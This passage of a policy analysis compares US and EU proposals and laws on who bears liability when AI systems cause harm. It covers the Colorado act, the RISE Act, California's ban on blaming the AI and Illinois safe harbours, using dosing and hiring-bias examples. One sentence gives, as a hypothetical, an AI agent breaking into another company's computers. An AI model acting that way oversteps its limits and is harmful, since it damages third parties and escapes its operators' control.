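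The patient would also have to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a practical safer design existed. One clause requires proof that the developer "accounted for" intended and foreseeable unintended uses, though the drafters presumably meant proof that it had failed to account for them. Although the bill makes the developer the first defendant, the patient would have no claim under it against either company if both had been careful.

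The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The obvious case is an agent that breaks into another company's computers. A wrong dose fits less well, because the AI only recommended it and the doctor acted on the recommendation.

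### Why start with the developer?

The best argument for starting with the developer is that it has information nobody else has and can protect the patients of every service built on its model with one correction. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill describes developers' access to design choices, training data and test results as "functionally exclusive". A filter protects only one firm's patients. In the earlier example, correcting the model cost $500,000 and a filter cost $2,000, so the software firm was the least-cost avoider. But if a filter works as well as the correction, the developer becomes the cheaper avoider once more than 250 firms use the model, because their filters together cost more than $500,000.

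Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) also argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see". This is a good reason to help victims with evidence, but not necessarily to make the developer pay first. The EU addresses this problem through disclosure and presumptions, which apply equally to the developer and the software firm.

### Remote uses and open-weight models

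Starting with the developer seems least fair when somebody uses the model in a way the developer could not have expected. To address this, the EU directive and the AI LEAD Act consider foreseeable use, and the institute's bills exclude parties whose contribution was too remote. But the developer may have forbidden a foreseeable use. If the developer's licence prohibits medical use and a software firm builds a dosage adviser anyway, the AI LEAD Act would make the firm liable for intentional misuse. The developer could be liable too, if it should have foreseen that customers would ignore the ban.

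Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the objection stronger. The developer cannot correct copies that other people hold, see how they use them or charge a fee to cover the risk. The institute's catastrophe bill would still make the developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any version of the model for five years after release. Under the product liability bill, a change does not count as a substantial alteration if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. That conflicts with Hilbert's view that a developer's liability should decrease when someone downstream removes the safeguards.

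The institute's position is persuasive if removing the safeguards is easy and the method is well known, because the developer can test for this before a release it cannot undo. The position is harder to defend if the later user added a dangerous ability that the original model lacked. The five-year limit also has little to do with how dangerous a model is, since an old model may become less dangerous as defences improve, or more dangerous if people find new ways to use it.

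The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm builds its adviser on such a model, the firm, not the model's maker, is liable for the model's defects. But charging nothing for a model is not enough to qualify for the exemption. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services might well be acting commercially, and a court would have to decide.

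### Small firms

In a draft federal statute, the AI policy writer Dean Ball objects that differing state rules aimed at developers particularly burden start-ups and open-source communities. He is objecting to regulation, and his draft would preserve the common law, but small developers could make a similar complaint about liability. The institute's computing threshold exempts most of them. The threshold is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. The institute left the number in brackets for legislatures to change.

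Small deployers should gain from these bills. Both of the institute's bills would void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability under the bills. Vermont's bill excludes individuals from its definition of "deployer", as well as businesses with fewer than 20 employees or products with fewer than 10,000 users. The doctor would not be liable under it, but a software firm with 15 employees might be, because the exclusion applies only to deployers and a firm that designs and codes its own adviser is also a developer.

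However, protecting deployers can make them less careful. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that used the system as intended could be dismissed from the case even if it had been careless, for instance by omitting a filter. Any incentive for the deployer to take care would then have to come from state negligence law or a contract with the developer.

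## Laws and bills that divide by fault or shield the developer

A law that holds the developer liable first can excuse a careless deployer. Colorado's legislature has instead told courts to compare each company's fault, and other lawmakers have proposed limits on developers' liability. Many of these rules assume that whoever uses an AI system in a particular setting knows that setting best.

### Colorado's division by fault

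The liability rules in Colorado's SB 26-189 (section 6-1-1707) cover only claims of unlawful discrimination in which an automated tool "materially influenced" an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. According to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act settles how courts allocate fault in discrimination suits that people could already bring. It gives nobody a new right to sue. A "deployer" under the act is whoever uses the tool, such as an employer that screens applicants with bought software.

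Subsection 2 requires courts to divide fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation", but it lists no factors for measuring fault. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required both to take reasonable care. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) points out that the new act drops this duty, so courts will have to find a standard elsewhere. Another firm, Goodwin, expects companies to keep testing their tools anyway to show that they took reasonable care (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

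Subsection 3 bars a court from using the section to assign part of the liability to the person who brings the claim, unless existing law already allows it. Subsection 4 creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so it does not remove any that other laws already provide. Goodwin reads subsection 4 as ruling out joint and several liability, and the section's title supports that reading, but the text does not go that far.

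Subsection 5 gives developers their main protection. A developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a manner the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and only if the tool materially influenced the decision.

Subsection 7 voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the tool in an unintended way, if the developer supplied the documentation the act requires. That documentation must describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how people should review its output. Both companies may still insure themselves.

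As of 20 November 2026, the act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's attorney general must first adopt rules. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber also wants to narrow a draft presumption about when a tool has materially influenced a decision. That presumption could also affect private lawsuits, because a developer owes nothing under section 6-1-1707 unless its tool materially influenced the decision.

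### A hiring tool and its documentation

In a variant of the running case, a developer sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool marks down people with gaps in their work history, so it rejects many women who took time off to raise children. An employer uses it to fill warehouse jobs, a use the developer advertised. A rejected applicant sues, and the court finds unlawful discrimination and a loss of $100,000. It puts 60% of the fault on the developer, which never tested the tool for this bias, and 40% on the employer, which never compared how many men and women the tool rejected. The developer owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. A contract term requiring the employer to reimburse the developer would be void.

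The employer then uses the same tool to choose managers, although the developer's documentation excludes this use. The tool rejects another woman because of the same flaw, and she also loses $100,000. The developer was just as careless, but this time it owes nothing under the act, and the employer presumably owes the full amount. If the developer supplied the required documentation, it can also enforce a promise by the employer to cover any liability.

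The table shows how the developer's wording could change the result, assuming the court divides fault 60–40 whenever both companies are liable.

| What the developer wrote | What the employer did | Developer owes | Employer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For ranking warehouse applicants" | ranked warehouse applicants | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| "For ranking warehouse applicants, not managers" | ranked managers | $0 | probably $100,000 |
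| "For ranking job applicants" | ranked managers | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Manual excludes managers, but a brochure recommends the tool for them | ranked managers | probably $60,000 | probably $40,000 |
| "Only for employers that check for bias every month" | ranked warehouse applicants without checking | $0 or $60,000 | $100,000 or $40,000 |

The brochure matters because the act joins its six tests with "or". A developer that advertises a use should not escape by excluding it in the manual. The developer might argue that the exemption for uses "not intended, documented, marketed" and so on applies because this use was not documented. A court would probably reject that reading, because the exemption would contradict the rule it belongs to if failing one test were enough.

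The monthly check is a harder case because the act refers to the "manner" in which the deployer used the tool, which could include the precautions the deployer took as well as the job it was filling. If a court accepts that reading, the developer can escape liability for the use it advertised by attaching conditions that few employers will meet.

Colorado's test also differs from those in the EU directive and the AI LEAD Act, which consider whether a use was foreseeable. If half of the developer's customers use the tool to choose managers, and the developer knows it, that use is plainly foreseeable. But under Colorado's act, the second woman's lawyer would have to argue that a developer intends a use if it knows about it, profits from it and does nothing to stop it.

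A developer that hides a flaw may also keep its exemption. If its tests had revealed the bias and it told nobody, it would have broken its duty to disclose known limitations, but only the attorney general can enforce that duty. Under the act, the developer needs proper documentation to enforce the employer's promise to cover it, but the exemption for unintended uses has no such condition. The woman might still have a claim under another law, because the Colorado General Assembly left existing remedies, including product liability, in place.

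The hiring tool may run on another company's general model. A company that makes a component does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into such a tool without the maker's "actual knowledge". A model company that never asks what its customers are building therefore has a better defence than one that asks. Its managers would have the same reason to avoid finding out as the managers who cancelled the test on drug doses. A general chatbot can fall outside the act altogether if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them.

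### The White House and Senator Blackburn

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, recommends that Congress not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The Trump administration calls AI development "inherently interstate" and wants one national standard instead of fifty conflicting ones. As CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026) explains, the framework is a set of proposals to Congress, so it does not bind any court.

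The recommendation doesn't specify whether "penalize" covers damages as well as fines. Suppose a swindler uses a model to imitate someone's voice and extort money. The state could not fine the developer for that crime. It is less clear whether the victim could sue the developer for negligence, because the White House also wants states to keep enforcing "laws of general applicability", such as negligence law, against developers. A state law written specifically for AI, like the Future of Life Institute's bills, would be more likely to be barred.

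The recommendation might protect even the developer of the hiring tool. An employer that discriminates is a third party acting unlawfully, so the developer could argue that Colorado should not make it pay for that discrimination, even if the employer used the tool as advertised. The woman would reply that the developer is paying for its own careless testing, and that a ban on discrimination applies to everyone. The outcome would depend on how Congress worded the law. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, objected that the framework would "promote corporate interests over the public interest" (EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026)).

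Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which takes a very different approach to liability. She had been working on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The draft would impose a duty of care on developers. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* summarises its liability rules, which closely follow those of the AI LEAD Act. They include the same four grounds for suing a developer and the same rule for deployers that modify or misuse a system.

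According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft also matches that bill on joint and several liability and on contract terms that limit liability. The draft would preserve state laws that apply generally. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn argues that companies selling flights or coffee pots already have a duty of care, and that technology companies should not be an exception. The comparison supports a duty to design products safely, but it does not settle who pays when a customer uses a coffee pot for something its maker has warned against.

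Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Barnes & Thornburg described it on 20 March. Other members of Congress have since tried to combine federal rules with limits on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June. In September, Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies in a bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Transformer reported in December that none of the three major proposals then in Congress would override stronger state laws.

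### The RISE Act

U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would create a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to:

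- publish a technical description of the product, covering its training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
- publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- tell professionals clearly about known limitations, the ways the product fails and where it is suitable.

The bill addresses almost exactly the dosing case. Its definition of "developer" includes companies that market a product under their own name, so the software firm could be immune as well as the developer. Suppose a jury again puts 40% of the fault on each company and 20% on the doctor. If liability is several and the jury may still assign fault to immune companies, the patient collects only $20,000. If the doctor is instead liable for the whole loss, the doctor pays $100,000 and probably cannot reclaim any of it from the companies.

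A developer that hid its test results would not qualify for immunity, because it would have failed to document a known limitation. The bill also denies immunity for recklessness and wilful misconduct. A developer that discovers a serious new failure after launch has 30 days to update its documents. Suppose it discovers the dosing error on 1 March and says nothing. A patient injured on 20 March might have no claim against the developer unless a court considered its silence reckless, but one injured on 10 April could sue if an update would have prevented the overdose.

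The doctor's own carelessness could also remove the immunity. The bill defines a learned professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A doctor who accepted the dose without checking it arguably did not exercise that judgment, and if so, the companies would lose their protection in the cases where they most need it. They would argue that the definition describes doctors in general, not what this doctor did on one occasion.

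Senator Cynthia Lummis does not regard the bill as a general shield. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office stresses that developers must disclose more and that professionals already have to verify what they tell their clients. Disclosure would help a doctor decide whether to buy the adviser, but a developer that has disclosed an error has less reason to correct it, because the doctor's insurer will pay for the injuries. The bill is in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* by the tracker PolicySoup. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

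### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature added the section through the bill AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The section applies to all kinds of civil claims, so the patient could rely on it.

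Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The software firm could not tell a California jury that the adviser was to blame, but it could still blame the doctor for not checking the dose. If jurors would otherwise have put 15% of the fault on the adviser, the law does not determine who should bear that share. The mock jurors who had to reassign the AI's share often gave some of it to the user or the victim.

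A developer may not blame its model by claiming that the model acted by itself, but it may make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called her bill "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)), while the law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The second description seems more accurate, because a developer that could not have foreseen an error may still avoid paying for it.

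### Safe harbours in the states

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have protected developers from claims over catastrophes. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that acts without meaningful human intervention and does what would be a crime if a person did it.

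The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill uses much the same thresholds to make developers strictly liable, whereas the Illinois bill would have used them to shield developers from liability. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer released a model that helped a criminal make a chemical weapon. Under the Illinois bill, 99 seriously injured people could sue the developer for negligence, but if there were 100, a developer with the required documents would owe them nothing. The published protocol would need only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests and precautions, and the bill sets no minimum standard for them.

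Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill never left the state senate, which sent it back to the committee on assignments on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois has since enacted a different bill, SB 315 (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). It covers incident reports and audits for large developers and gives victims no new right to sue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

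Another kind of safe harbour, promoted by the organisation Fathom, would give companies some protection from liability if they volunteered for certification and an independent body confirmed that they met a heightened standard of care for a particular risk. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that a Californian bill to create this scheme, SB 813, failed to advance fully in 2025, and that Fathom planned a new version with changes to the legal protection. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. The liability protection in the enacted law may therefore differ from the one described here.

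Other states have been more cautious. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification (Fathom (2026)), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot programme. Certification improves on the disclosures in the RISE Act and the Illinois bill because someone other than the developer examines the product. In the dosing case, the value of certification to the patient would depend on whether the certifier tested the adviser on this drug.

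### Who knows how the system will be used

The case for these rules is strongest when the harm depends on a choice that only the user could make. The employer decided to rank managers with a tool meant for warehouse jobs. It also had records of how many men and women had applied and whom it had hired, so it could have noticed the bias. The developer may not have known how the tool was being used or seen those records.

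Making the developer pay for harm from excluded uses would also make careful customers pay for losses that careless ones cause. Suppose 1,000 employers buy the tool and ten of them use it to choose managers, each causing a $100,000 loss. If the developer has to pay 60% of those losses, its share would be $600,000, or $600 per customer. The 990 employers that followed the manual would pay nearly all of this through higher prices.

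This reasoning supports Colorado's rule better than the RISE Act. In Colorado, a developer is still responsible for the uses it advertised. The RISE Act would protect the developer even for those uses, on the ground that the doctor can verify the output. The doctor knows the patient's weight, illnesses and other medicines, but cannot run thousands of test cases to find out how often the model makes mistakes with a drug. This reasoning supports the Illinois bill even less. A criminal who builds a weapon controls how the model is used, but is unlikely to compensate 100 victims.

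### Disclaimers and unpaid shares

A developer can easily write an exclusion. If it tested its tool only on warehouse applicants, it can exclude every other use, keep selling to anyone, and leave its customers with the liability. Goodwin expects the Colorado act to encourage developers to define intended uses clearly in their contracts. Clear definitions would help employers that read the contract and can choose another tool, but they would do little for the rejected applicant, who never saw the contract and had no say in the choice of tool.

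Courts could discourage empty exclusions by looking at what the developer did as well as what it wrote. A developer that blocks rankings for management jobs, or stops serving customers who ignore the restriction, has shown that it means the exclusion in its manual. One that offers "manager" as an option in the tool's menu has arguably "configured" the tool for that use, even if the manual excludes it. The wording of Colorado's act allows this approach but does not require it.

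Dividing liability by fault also makes victims bear the share of any party that cannot pay. If the employer is bankrupt and no other law makes the developer liable for the whole loss, the woman who applied for the warehouse job collects $60,000. The woman who applied to be a manager collects nothing, even though the developer is solvent and its tool rejected both women for the same reason. Under the RISE Act, a patient whose doctor had no insurance or savings could go unpaid while two profitable companies kept their immunity.

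Requiring insurance for whichever party an exemption leaves liable would reduce this risk. Colorado's act allows employers to insure against discrimination claims but does not require them to, so an applicant may learn only after winning in court whether anyone can pay.
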